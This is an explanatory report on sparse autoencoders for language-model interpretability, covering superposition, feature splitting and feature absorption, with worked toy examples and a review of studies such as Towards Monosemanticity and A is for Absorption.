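# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders, and the limits on separating hierarchical and overlapping concepts

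## What a sparse autoencoder does, and what it was hoped to find

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state of the larger network as a sum of a few learned directions, chosen from thousands or millions. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. It appeals to researchers because many of the learned directions correspond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Early on, researchers found a complication called feature splitting. When an autoencoder has more directions available, several narrower ones often replace a direction that covered a broad topic in a smaller autoencoder.

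### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At every layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. This list is also a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. The two small models mainly studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) have activations with 512 or 1,024 entries. In some layers, the entries are called neurons. An activation can be read one entry at a time if each entry tracks one property of the text, but often an entry responds to several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and an observer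 who knows only that it is active learns little about the text.

The alternative is to look for directions instead of entries. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a property of its input by a direction in activation space, and the whole activation is roughly a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how strongly its property is present. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen", though this result is contested. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls the properties features and stresses that a feature may be a very nonlinear function of the text. Working out that a passage is about dogs can take any amount of computation, and the hypothesis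 concerns only the last step, from the feature's value to the activation.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. A network with more than n features must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Overlap causes interference, meaning that a reading along one feature's direction also picks up some of every overlapping feature that is present. Interference can still be low, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n and most features are sparse. Very few features are present on any given token, so two overlapping features seldom occur together.

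*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, so the activation is +1 when only the first is present and −1 when only the second is. If each is present on 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the other, they cancel on 0.25 per cent of inputs. On all other inputs, the sign of the activation gives both features correctly. The expected squared error, summed over the two features, is 0.005, compared with 0.05 for a network that used the dimension for one feature and ignored the other. This result depends on reading the sign, which is a nonlinear step. A purely linear readout recovers at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

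Training produces such arrangements without anyone designing them. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two opposed pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

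In the pentagon, each of the two neurons has to respond to several features, so superposition explains polysemantic neurons. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron was active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. This happens because a neuron that covers two features ambiguously can lower a language model's prediction error more than a neuron that covers one feature cleanly. Single neurons are therefore the wrong place to look for individual features, whether or not there is superposition.

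### The autoencoder, step by step

A sparse autoencoder works from activations alone. Nobody tells it which features exist. Given an activation x, the encoder subtracts a bias b, computes for each of its units a weighted sum of the entries plus an offset, and sets every negative result to zero (this last operation is the ReLU). The result is a list z, usually much longer than x and, after training, mostly zeros. The decoder then multiplies each entry of z by a direction belonging to that unit, adds up the products and puts b back, which gives the reconstruction x̂:

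z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Each unit of z is a latent, and the inputs on which it is above zero form a region of activation space that one can compare with the cases of a concept. The columns of the matrix D are the latents' directions, and together they make up the dictionary. Training adjusts E, D, b and c over a great many activations, some eight billion in the experiments of Bricken and colleagues, so as to make this quantity small on average:

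loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' activations times a constant λ that the researcher picks. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could copy x using hundreds of latents at once and explain nothing. Every column of D must also have length one. Otherwise, as Cunningham and colleagues note, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by lengthening its directions and shrinking the activations to match. For example, doubling a direction's length and halving its latent's activation halves that latent's contribution to the penalty.

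For example, suppose a two-dimensional activation space has three features, represented by unit vectors 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for Arabic script, (−0.5, 0.87) for DNA sequences and (−0.5, −0.87) for chess notation. Suppose also that training has found these directions, that the encoder and decoder both use them, and that b and c are zero. If a token of Arabic text has the activation (2, 0), the encoder's three sums are 2, −1 and −1. The two negative sums are interference, and the ReLU sets them to zero, leaving z = (2, 0, 0). The decoder then returns 2 × (1, 0), which equals the input. With λ = 0.1, the error adds 0 to the loss and the penalty adds 0.2.

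Training would not quite stop there, because an offset that lowers the first latent from 2 to 1.95 reduces the total loss slightly, from 0.2 to 0.1975. The squared error rises to 0.0025, but the penalty falls to 0.195. The L1 penalty therefore pushes all activations below their true size. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by dropping the penalty, so that the loss is the reconstruction error alone. Its TopK encoder instead keeps the k largest sums on each input and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, the Arabic token keeps its full 2. At equal sparsity, the TopK autoencoders also reconstructed activations better than ReLU ones, by a margin that grew with autoencoder size.

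The same example shows why sparsity matters. Adding the DNA feature at strength 1 to the Arabic token changes the activation to (1.5, 0.87). The encoder's sums are then 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the DNA latent stays at zero even though the feature is present. A slower procedure that searched for the sparsest combination of the three arrows would find the right strengths, 2 for Arabic and 1 for DNA. Bricken and colleagues still preferred the single pass, partly because it can handle very large datasets and partly because a search might recover features that the network, which runs no such search, cannot use. When all three features are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel to (0, 0), and no method can distinguish that input from one with no features.

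In the example, the encoder and decoder share their directions, as they do in the autoencoders of Cunningham and colleagues. Bricken and colleagues let them differ. A latent's encoder weights then determine when it fires, and its column in D determines what it adds to the reconstruction. In their trained autoencoders, latents with similar columns had encoder weights that pointed further apart, which kept one from firing on the other's inputs. What a latent adds to the reconstruction can therefore be broader or narrower than the set of cases it fires on.

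Width is the number of latents in the dictionary. It is three in the example, 512 to 131,072 in the experiments of Bricken and colleagues, and 16 million in the largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4. Width can overstate how many latents are in use, because some stop firing during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 per cent of latents die without countermeasures, and 7 per cent die in their largest autoencoder with them. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. Under TopK, L0 equals k. The L1 penalty is a rough substitute for L0 that adds up the sizes of the activations instead of counting them.

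### Concepts, features and latents

In this report, a concept is a category that people use, such as "dog". A feature is a property that the network represents, supposedly as a direction. A latent is a unit of the autoencoder. The early papers call these units features too. Shi and colleagues call them latents because it still has to be shown that they match the network's features.

Features are the hardest of these to define. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would include mixtures such as cat-plus-car. They also considered counting only what humans understand, but a network that predicts protein folding may rely on chemistry that nobody has described yet. They tentatively settled on a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and they admit that this definition is slightly circular.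 So there is no independent list of a language model's features to check a dictionary against. Researchers mostly check latents against concepts instead, and mismatches can be easy to overlook. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fires only on apostrophes, but not on all of them, because other latents respond to the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't".

Two relations between concepts, hierarchy and overlap, also matter throughout this report. "Dog" and "labrador", an example from Dorrell's *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), are parent and child: whenever the child is present, so is the parent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines a hierarchy of features by the same implication. An input can contain no dog, a dog of another breed, or a labrador, but never a labrador that isn't a dog. "Blue" and "triangle"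 overlap because some things are both, but neither concept contains the other, so all four combinations of present and absent occur. Overlapping concepts can be statistically independent, whereas a child's presence always carries information about its parent.

If a network has a feature for "dog" and another for "labrador", its activation for a labrador should contain both features' directions. A dictionary with one latent per feature would then need two active latents to describe a labrador and one to describe a poodle.

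### The hope

Cunningham and colleagues give the most exact statement of the original aim. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of unknown directions, the network's true features, and want the autoencoder to learn a dictionary in which each direction has a close counterpart. A wide enough dictionary would then have one latent for each feature, but nobody knows how wide that is, because nobody knows how many features there are. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealized set of features that the method would return if the dictionary had unlimited size. They took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

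The approach came from sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed in the 1990s to explain how the brain processes sensory input. Sparse coding describes each input using a few elements from a larger learned dictionary. Researchers in that field also proved theorems on when such a description is unique, which gave some reason to think that a sparse dictionary might be the right one, rather than just one that allows short descriptions.

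Early results were encouraging. Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. When the features fired independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered them perfectly, one latent per feature. In a real one-layer language model, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13 per cent of the tokens in their data, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent fires and 98 per cent of those on which it fires strongly. The neuron most correlated with the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Cunningham and colleagues scored each latent by having a language model describe it and then predict its activity from the description. Their latents scored higher than neurons and the directions found by older statistical methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers and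 almost disappeared in the last.

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary may not match the features the network uses. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, but it doesn't measure whether those latents correspond to the network's features. The hope that they do rests on the assumption that the sparsest accurate description is also the one that uses the network's features. Gao and colleagues note a limiting case where this assumption fails. An infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input (k = 1) could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its directions densely over the space, and its dictionary would show no structure.

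Real dictionaries differ from the hoped-for list in less extreme ways. In feature splitting, a wider dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones, such as a "dog" latent with latents for individual breeds. In feature absorption, a parent latent fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent has taken over its role in those cases. For example, a "dog" latent might stay at zero on labradors.

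## Splitting is observed and read in two ways, 2023 to 2024

### From one base64 latent to several

Bricken and colleagues named feature splitting in 2023, after training dictionaries of increasing width on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. The first three dictionaries had 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents and used the same L1 penalty weight λ, so differences between them came mainly from width.

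Their clearest case concerns base64, which writes arbitrary computer data as letters, digits and two symbols. The narrowest dictionary had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The second dictionary had three. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third had no obvious pattern until the researchers noticed how strongly it responded to the token ICAgICAg, which decodes to six spaces. Its strongest examples contained stretches that decode to ASCII, the standard code for plain English text, while none of the strongest examples for the other two did. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents.

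The digit and letter latents also affect the model's predictions differently. Both raise the probability of roughly the same next tokens, but the digit latent raises the probability of digits much less. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a non-digit always follows a single-digit token in a base64 string. The autoencoder was not trained on the model's output, so nothing in its loss favoured latents with different effects on that output.

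Many other latents responded to one word in one kind of text. The narrowest dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical writing, which made general words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had one for "the" in machine learning, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and one for "the" in abstract algebra and topology, which made "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely. An even wider dictionary had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the". Bricken and colleagues linked latents of different widths that had similar activations. The links didn't form a tree, because some latents merged from one width to the next while others split.

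In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found splitting in a far larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Their dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. A single "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, all with directions close to the original. But some latents in the larger dictionaries had no broader counterpart in the smallest one. For example, the 4-million and 34-million dictionaries had a group of earthquake latents near the San Francisco ones, but none of the nearest latents in the 1-million dictionary seemed related to earthquakes.

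### Width as resolution

Bricken and colleagues read splitting as a change of resolution. On their account, the network's true features come in clusters of similar features with similar directions. A narrow dictionary has too few latents for all of them, so each latent covers a whole cluster and is less specific. A wider dictionary divides the same clusters among more specific latents.

Overlapping directions cause interference, so this account needs a reason for a network to give similar features similar directions. Bricken and colleagues suggest that it does so because similar features have similar effects on the output. For example, full stops in different kinds of text should all lead the network to predict a space and a capital letter next. If a network has several features for full stops, those features should therefore produce similar neuron activations.

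The account also explains why narrow dictionaries contained many latents that fired on every instance of a single token, such as the letter P at the start of a word. These latents had looked like mistakes, because a network has simpler ways to learn what usually follows a given token and no obvious reason to use neurons for it. In wider dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many P latents for different contexts, each with its own predictions. They interpreted the single P latent as a coarse version of all of these. If they are right, choosing the correct number of latents matters less than it seems, and a narrow dictionary is a useful summary of a wide one.

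Templeton and colleagues measured how a dictionary's width affects which concepts it represents. They checked which of 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) had a latent. More frequent concepts were more likely to have one. A concept had an even chance when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that still fired. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was slightly below one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of representing a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

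Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them. They add that the reconstruction can still contain a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together be enough to specify New York City.

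That example is a problem for the resolution reading. If two general latents can already describe New York City, a third latent for the city adds no information, and its appearance in a wider dictionary needn't mean that the network has a separate feature for it. Bricken and colleagues saw the same problem with "the" in physics texts. The network might have one feature for the word and another for the subject, and the L1 penalty might be pushing the autoencoder to merge them. They still thought the network probably has some dedicated features for such pairs, because a dedicated feature allows a sharper prediction. With separate features, the network's prediction after "the" in a physics text has to be the sum of two adjustments, one towards words that follow "the" and one towards words common in physics.

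### Combinations as a product of the sparsity cost

Till (2024) argues in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* that merging explains most of what Bricken and colleagues saw. Till defines true features as directions that affect the network's output in an understandable way and are atomic, meaning that the sum of two true features isn't automatically a third. When two such features often occur together, an autoencoder can lower its penalty by giving the pair its own latent.

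To check this, suppose that a network represents three colours and three shapes with six orthogonal unit directions, and that every input has exactly one colour and one shape, each at strength 1. A blue triangle has the activation blue + triangle. An autoencoder with one latent per feature has six latents and reconstructs each input exactly with two of them, each at activation 1, so the L1 penalty is 2 before multiplying by λ.

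The alternative is one latent for each of the nine combinations. Since blue + triangle has length √2, the unit direction for the "blue triangle" latent is (blue + triangle)/√2. At activation √2, this latent reproduces the input exactly, with an L1 penalty of about 1.41. The encoder can compute this activation in a single pass by weighting the blue and triangle directions by √2 each and subtracting √2. The result is √2 for a blue triangle, 0 for an input that shares only the colour or only the shape, and negative for everything else, so only the right latent is active after the ReLU.

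Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, so only the penalty distinguishes them, and it is 29 per cent lower for the dictionary of combinations. Researchers use the term composition for cases where one latent represents a combination of independent features. The reduction in the penalty is the same even if colour and shape are completely independent.

The change can also happen one latent at a time. An autoencoder with the six separate latents can use a seventh for blue triangles and switch off the "blue" and "triangle" latents on those inputs. For the "blue" latent, this means adding a negative encoder weight on the triangle direction. If all nine combinations are equally common, the losses are as follows.

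| Dictionary | Latents | Average number active | Average L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate colours and shapes | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Separate, plus "blue triangle" | 7 | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| All combinations | 9 | 1 | 1.41 |

With seven latents, the "blue" latent no longer fires on blue triangles, a gap like the one in feature absorption. With nine, the dictionary has no latent for blue. Someone who saw only those nine latents would find clear, nameable categories but no sign that the network represents colour separately from shape.

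Replacing the L1 penalty with TopK doesn't remove the incentive. With k = 1, the six separate latents can reproduce an input's colour or its shape but not both, while the nine combined latents can still reproduce both.

The example favours composition by giving every feature the same strength. If blue has strength 2 and triangle strength 1, the "blue triangle" latent leaves a squared error of at least 0.5. With λ = 0.1, it lowers the penalty by only about 0.09, so separate latents give a lower total loss. Till expects a wide autoencoder to respond by adding latents for the same pair, each for a different ratio of the two strengths. Combinations could then take up a lot of width. Even without differences in strength, 100 colours and 100 shapes need 200 separate latents but 10,000 combined ones.

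As a result, the autoencoder may leave out rare features. Till considers a network with three features, two of them common and often together, and an autoencoder with only three latents. The autoencoder can use one latent for each feature, or use the third for the common pair and leave out the rare feature. Till gives no figures, but the trade-off can be calculated for perpendicular features of strength 1 and λ = 0.1. The pair latent lowers the loss by about 0.06 each time the pair occurs. Leaving out the rare feature raises the loss by about 0.9 each time that feature occurs, because the squared error rises by 1 and the penalty falls by 0.1. The pair latent therefore gives a lower total loss if the pair is more than about 15 times as common as the rare feature. A smaller λ raises that ratio, but it also weakens the pressure towards sparse codes that the method depends on.

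The argument reverses the explanation that Bricken and colleagues gave for their latents. Suppose the network has separate features for "the", mathematical writing, topology and abstract algebra. A narrow dictionary would use a latent for the most common combination, "the" in mathematical writing. A wider one could have latents for rarer combinations, such as "the" in mathematical writing about topology. The latents would become more specific as the dictionary widened, even though the network's features stayed broad.

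### Evidence for and against each reading

Clusters of similar directions are consistent with both readings. In the colour and shape example, the directions for "blue triangle" and "blue square" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even though the six underlying colour and shape features are all perpendicular. The nine combinations therefore cluster by colour and by shape. "Blue triangle" is also a narrower version of both "blue" and "triangle", so the links from broad to narrow latents form a grid instead of a tree, much as Bricken and colleagues observed. One reader of Till's post found that the latents of an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, an older language model, were much closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions were, but tightly packed true features would also produce that result.

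Two checks by Bricken and colleagues make it less likely that splitting is mere noise. In the first, they trained a second language model from a different random start. Its autoencoder had a similar base64 latent, whose activations had a correlation of 0.85 with the original's. The median correlation between a latent and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. In the second, they shuffled the original model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of its latents fired on single tokens, and most of the others made little sense. The ordinary latents therefore reflect something the model learned. But the checks don't rule out latents that stand for pairs of features. A pair that is common in the training text will be common in both language models, and a latent for it will reduce the sparsity penalty in each.

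The base64 latents suggest that each reading may be right in some cases. The digit latent could be a combination, since digits also occur outside base64 and base64 strings also contain letters. The ASCII latent is harder to explain as a combination. Whether a base64 string encodes plain text is a property of base64 strings in particular, so this latent looks like a real subcategory that the researchers hadn't expected the model to represent.

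Till proposed two tests that could distinguish between the readings. The first is to check whether the direction for "the" in mathematical writing is roughly a weighted sum of the directions for "the" and for mathematical writing. If many groups of latents fit this pattern, that would be good evidence that splitting comes from the autoencoder. The second is to add a penalty to the loss for dictionary directions that are far from perpendicular. If the true features are nearly perpendicular, the penalty should barely worsen reconstruction, and features that combinations had displaced from the dictionary should appear.

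A reader tried a version of this penalty on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828, while the number of active latents rose from about 17 to about 18. The drop in reconstruction was small, but this was a single quick run with an improvised formula. Finding that the new latents stood for separate features would have supported Till's reading, but the reader didn't report whether they did.

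Toy models can test the incentive directly, because the researcher chooses their features. Another reader described one in which the true features were perpendicular and the autoencoder learned only combinations of them, never an individual feature. This shows that composition can happen in training as well as in theory but, as the reader noted, it doesn't prove that the same happens in a larger model. The true features of a real language model aren't known, so latents can't be compared with them. Describing a latent in words doesn't show whether it represents one feature or a combination, because "blue triangle" is as easy to describe as "blue". Shi and colleagues also point out that an autoencoder can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one feature into several latents.

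One of Till's readers agreed that unlimited width would produce useless dictionaries, but preferred too much splitting to too little, because one can still trace a network's computations through features cut into smaller pieces. Till replied that rare features could be missing altogether, even from combinations of features. Templeton and colleagues were concerned about safety research, where an analysis of dishonesty in a model could give different results if the dictionary happened to group the finer concepts differently, though they had seen no evidence of this in their own work.

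## Absorption: why sparsity leaves gaps in general concepts, 2024 to 2026

In the colour and shape example, an extra latent for blue triangles switched off the "blue" latent on those inputs. Chanin and colleagues found similar gaps in autoencoders for a real language model and named the effect feature absorption. These gaps are easy to overlook because people usually interpret a latent by looking at inputs where it fires. A researcher can find the inputs it misses only by testing a concept whose instances are all known in advance.

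### The first-letter task

Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a token as their test concept. It is easy to label across a whole vocabulary and gives 26 concepts with no ambiguous cases. Each letter is also the parent of many narrower concepts. For example, "short" is one of many tokens that start with S.

Their main model was Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They gave it prompts with solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply, and took the activation at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, on 80 per cent of the tokens and tested it on the rest. The probe's weights also form a direction, which they used as an estimate of the model's own direction for a feature such as "starts with S". If the probe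 detects a token's first letter but the latent for that letter doesn't activate, the activation contains the information and the autoencoder has failed to isolate it.

The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind that covers every layer of the model. Chanin and colleagues tested widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 at many values of L0. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder weights were closest to the probe's direction. One or two latents usually stood out, and a different selection method gave nearly the same results.

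They scored each latent by precision, the share of its firings that are correct, and recall, the share of the letter's tokens on which it fires. The F1 score combines the two and equals 1 only when both are perfect. No autoencoder matched the probes. Latents were precise but missed many tokens at low L0, while at high L0 they missed few tokens but fired on many wrong ones. The best average F1 came at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the best L0 varied by letter.

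Chanin and colleagues address the objection that the probe learned from labels and the autoencoder didn't. They tested only latents that look like first-letter detectors when someone inspects their activity, and they argue that such a latent ought to behave as it appears to. They also checked that the model uses these latents by setting the latent for a token's true first letter to zero and raising the latent for another letter to its usual level. With the best autoencoders in layers 7 to 9, the model's answer often changed to the new letter. But the intervention worked completely on some tokens and had no effect on others, which the averages don't show.

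### The token "short"

The clearest example comes from a layer-3 autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S" and has an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on "snake", "soggy", "steam" and "soccer" but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead.

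Latent 1085's dictionary direction contains a little of the S direction. Its cosine similarity with the probe is 0.12, compared with 0.52 for latent 6510 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction (5 × 0.12 = 0.60) as latent 6510 does on other words.

To test whether the model depends on this contribution, Chanin and colleagues ablated one latent at a time by setting it to zero. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the wrong ones. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference far more than ablating any other latent. This might have happened only because the model can't spell a word once its identity is gone, so they repeated the test after removing the S component from latent 1085's direction. Ablating what remained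 had no significant effect, which showed that the model was getting the letter S from the small component that the "short" latent shares with the probe.

Absorption differs from ordinary splitting. In a layer-0 autoencoder, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". Together they cover the letter, and each has a simple description. Latent 6510 has no such description, because no one would look for the category "starts with S, except for 'short'".

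### How often it happens

The absorption rate measures how common such cases are. To calculate it, Chanin and colleagues first had to allow for ordinary splitting, so that the uppercase and lowercase "L" latents wouldn't count as gaps in each other. They trained classifiers on the k most useful latents for a letter and increased k as long as the next latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. The latents chosen this way are the letter's main latents, and "L" has two.

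They then collected the tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which every main latent was zero, and estimated the effect of ablating each active latent. A token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly.

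The absorption rate was higher in sparser autoencoders and in wider ones. The average across letters ranged from near zero to about a third. The rate showed no obvious trend across layers, but it varied widely between letters. The effect of width is a problem for the view that splitting is a matter of resolution, because the wider dictionaries also had less reliable general latents.

The measure probably undercounts absorption because it misses cases in which several latents share the parent's role and cases in which a main latent fires very weakly instead of staying at zero. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write the answer, so ablating latents at the original word changes little. Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds after inspecting examples and report that a range of values gives similar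 results. They also describe a variant that replaces ablation with the share of the probe's direction that each latent contributes. It would work at every layer and could include weak firing, but it gives no direct evidence that the model uses the absorbing latent.

First letters remain a standard test. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses them to measure absorption and splitting, and counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 score is above 0.4. But few concepts have labels this complete. Chanin and colleagues worry that a latent could seem to track deception but miss some kinds of it because other latents have absorbed them. Nobody has a complete list of deceptive outputs to check such a latent against.

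### Why sparsity rewards the gap

Chanin and colleagues at first only suspected that the pressure for sparsity causes absorption. They later added a proof for a simple case. Let f₁ be the parent's direction and f₂ the child's, both of length one and perpendicular. Every input contains the parent alone, the parent and child together, or neither, and each feature that is present has strength 1. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the weights of two latents:

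- parent latent: encoder weights f₁ − δf₂, dictionary direction f₁
- child latent: encoder weights f₂, dictionary direction f₂ + δf₁

At δ = 0, each latent represents one feature. As δ rises, the parent latent's encoder subtracts more of the child's direction, and the child latent's dictionary direction includes more of the parent's.

If only the parent is present, the activation is f₁. The parent latent fires at 1, the child latent stays at 0, and the reconstruction is f₁. If both are present, the activation is f₁ + f₂. The parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1, so the reconstruction is

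(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The parent's direction that disappears from one latent reappears in the other, so the reconstruction is exact for every δ. Only the L1 cost changes. If a share q of inputs has the parent alone and a share c has both, the average cost before multiplying by λ is

q + c(2 − δ)

The average sparsity penalty falls steadily as δ rises, as long as the child sometimes occurs. Suppose the parent is present on 25 per cent of inputs and the child on 5 per cent, so that q = 0.20 and c = 0.05. The average penalty is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 without absorption and 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 with full absorption.

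The penalty reduction in this calculation is too large for most real autoencoders. At δ = 1, the child latent's direction f₁ + f₂ has length √2, but autoencoders usually keep every dictionary direction at length one. If the direction is scaled down to length one, the child latent has to fire at √2 instead of 1. The average penalty is then 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41, or about 0.27. Absorption still lowers the penalty, but by 0.03 instead of 0.05.

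| δ | Parent latent when both are present | L1 cost as in the proof | L1 cost with unit-length directions | Average number active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a post by members of the same team, describes a training run with these frequencies. The autoencoder had four latents for four perpendicular features, one of which was the child of another. When only the parent was present, its latent fired at 0.99. When both were present, the parent latent stayed at zero and the child latent fired at 1.42, about √2. The two unrelated features each had a latent that responded only to that feature.

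The proof shows that δ = 1 has the lowest loss within one family of solutions, but not that training must end up in that family. Some solutions outside it have a lower loss, because lowering all activations slightly reduces the penalty by more than it raises the error, as with the Arabic latent earlier. With unit-length directions, the activations on any input must add up to at least the length of the vector they rebuild, which is 1 for the parent alone and √2 for parent and child together. Full absorption reaches both limits, so no exact reconstruction of these inputs has a lower penalty. Real activations contain many other features, and this lower bound doesn't show which combinations of them would have the lowest penalty. Chanin and colleagues nonetheless state in their abstract that optimizing for sparsity causes absorption whenever features form a hierarchy, which is broader than what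 they prove. Later work on the L1 penalty derives a more general condition for when separate parent and child latents are stable.

Equal strengths are another simplification. Absorption removes more of the sparsity penalty when the child is much stronger than the parent, as in a case like "short". Suppose the child has strength 8 and the parent strength 1. On an input with both, separate latents incur a penalty of 9, while a merged unit-length latent incurs √65, or about 8.06. Merging therefore removes 94 per cent of the parent's penalty, compared with 59 per cent at equal strengths. The merged direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the parent's, the same as that between the "short" latent and the S probe.

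The Gemma Scope autoencoders, however, don't use an L1 penalty. They are JumpReLU autoencoders, in which a latent fires only if it exceeds a threshold, and their training limits the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations. The last column of the table is therefore the relevant one for "short". Full absorption means one fewer active latent whenever the child is present, but partial absorption doesn't reduce the number, so the proof's steady downward slope doesn't apply to these autoencoders.

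An experiment by Chanin and colleagues suggests that limiting the number of active latents is enough to produce absorption. They used batch TopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs. Their data had twelve perpendicular features, including a parent present on 40 per cent of inputs and a child present on 60 per cent of those. The other ten were each present on 15 per cent of inputs. An average of 2.14 features were present per input, but the autoencoder could use an average of only two latents. Absorption reduces the average needed to 1.9, which is within the limit, and the trained autoencoder showed a clear absorption pattern. Because the limit was below the average number of features present, the experiment doesn't show whether a looser limit would also have led to absorption.

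### When co-occurrence is looser

In the proof, features have fixed strengths and the child never occurs without its parent. Chanin and colleagues relaxed both conditions in toy models. When the parent's strength varied, they found partial absorption, in which the child latent's direction contained a fixed amount of the parent, about 0.78, and the parent latent fired only to make up the difference. With both features at strength 1, the parent latent fired at 0.22. With the parent at 0.90 it fired at 0.12, and with the parent at 0.75 it stayed at zero. The parent latent therefore responds strongly to the parent alone, but faintly or not at all when the child is present.

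In another run, the child occurred with its parent 95 per cent of the time and alone 5 per cent of the time. When the child occurs alone, a merged latent causes reconstruction error by adding some of the parent's direction. With an L1 penalty weight of 0.005, the parent latent still fired at 0.61 when both features were present, but with a weight of 0.02 it stayed at zero. A strong enough penalty can therefore produce absorption even between features that only tend to occur together.

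*Broken Latents*, a follow-up post by the same group, found similar gaps even when the features were independent. The autoencoder had eight latents, and each of the four features was present on 20 per cent of inputs. Two latents died and one duplicated another. One of the rest represented a combination of two features, and it fired in place of their separate latents when both were present. Till had predicted this composition, which leaves a gap in each of the two general latents.

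The toy runs therefore show two separate causes of latents that combine features. Independent features were combined only when the autoencoder had spare latents, since an autoencoder with exactly one latent per feature had recovered them perfectly. A parent and child were combined even without spare latents. The child never occurs alone, so no input requires a latent for the child without its parent, and the child's latent can represent both without an extra latent.

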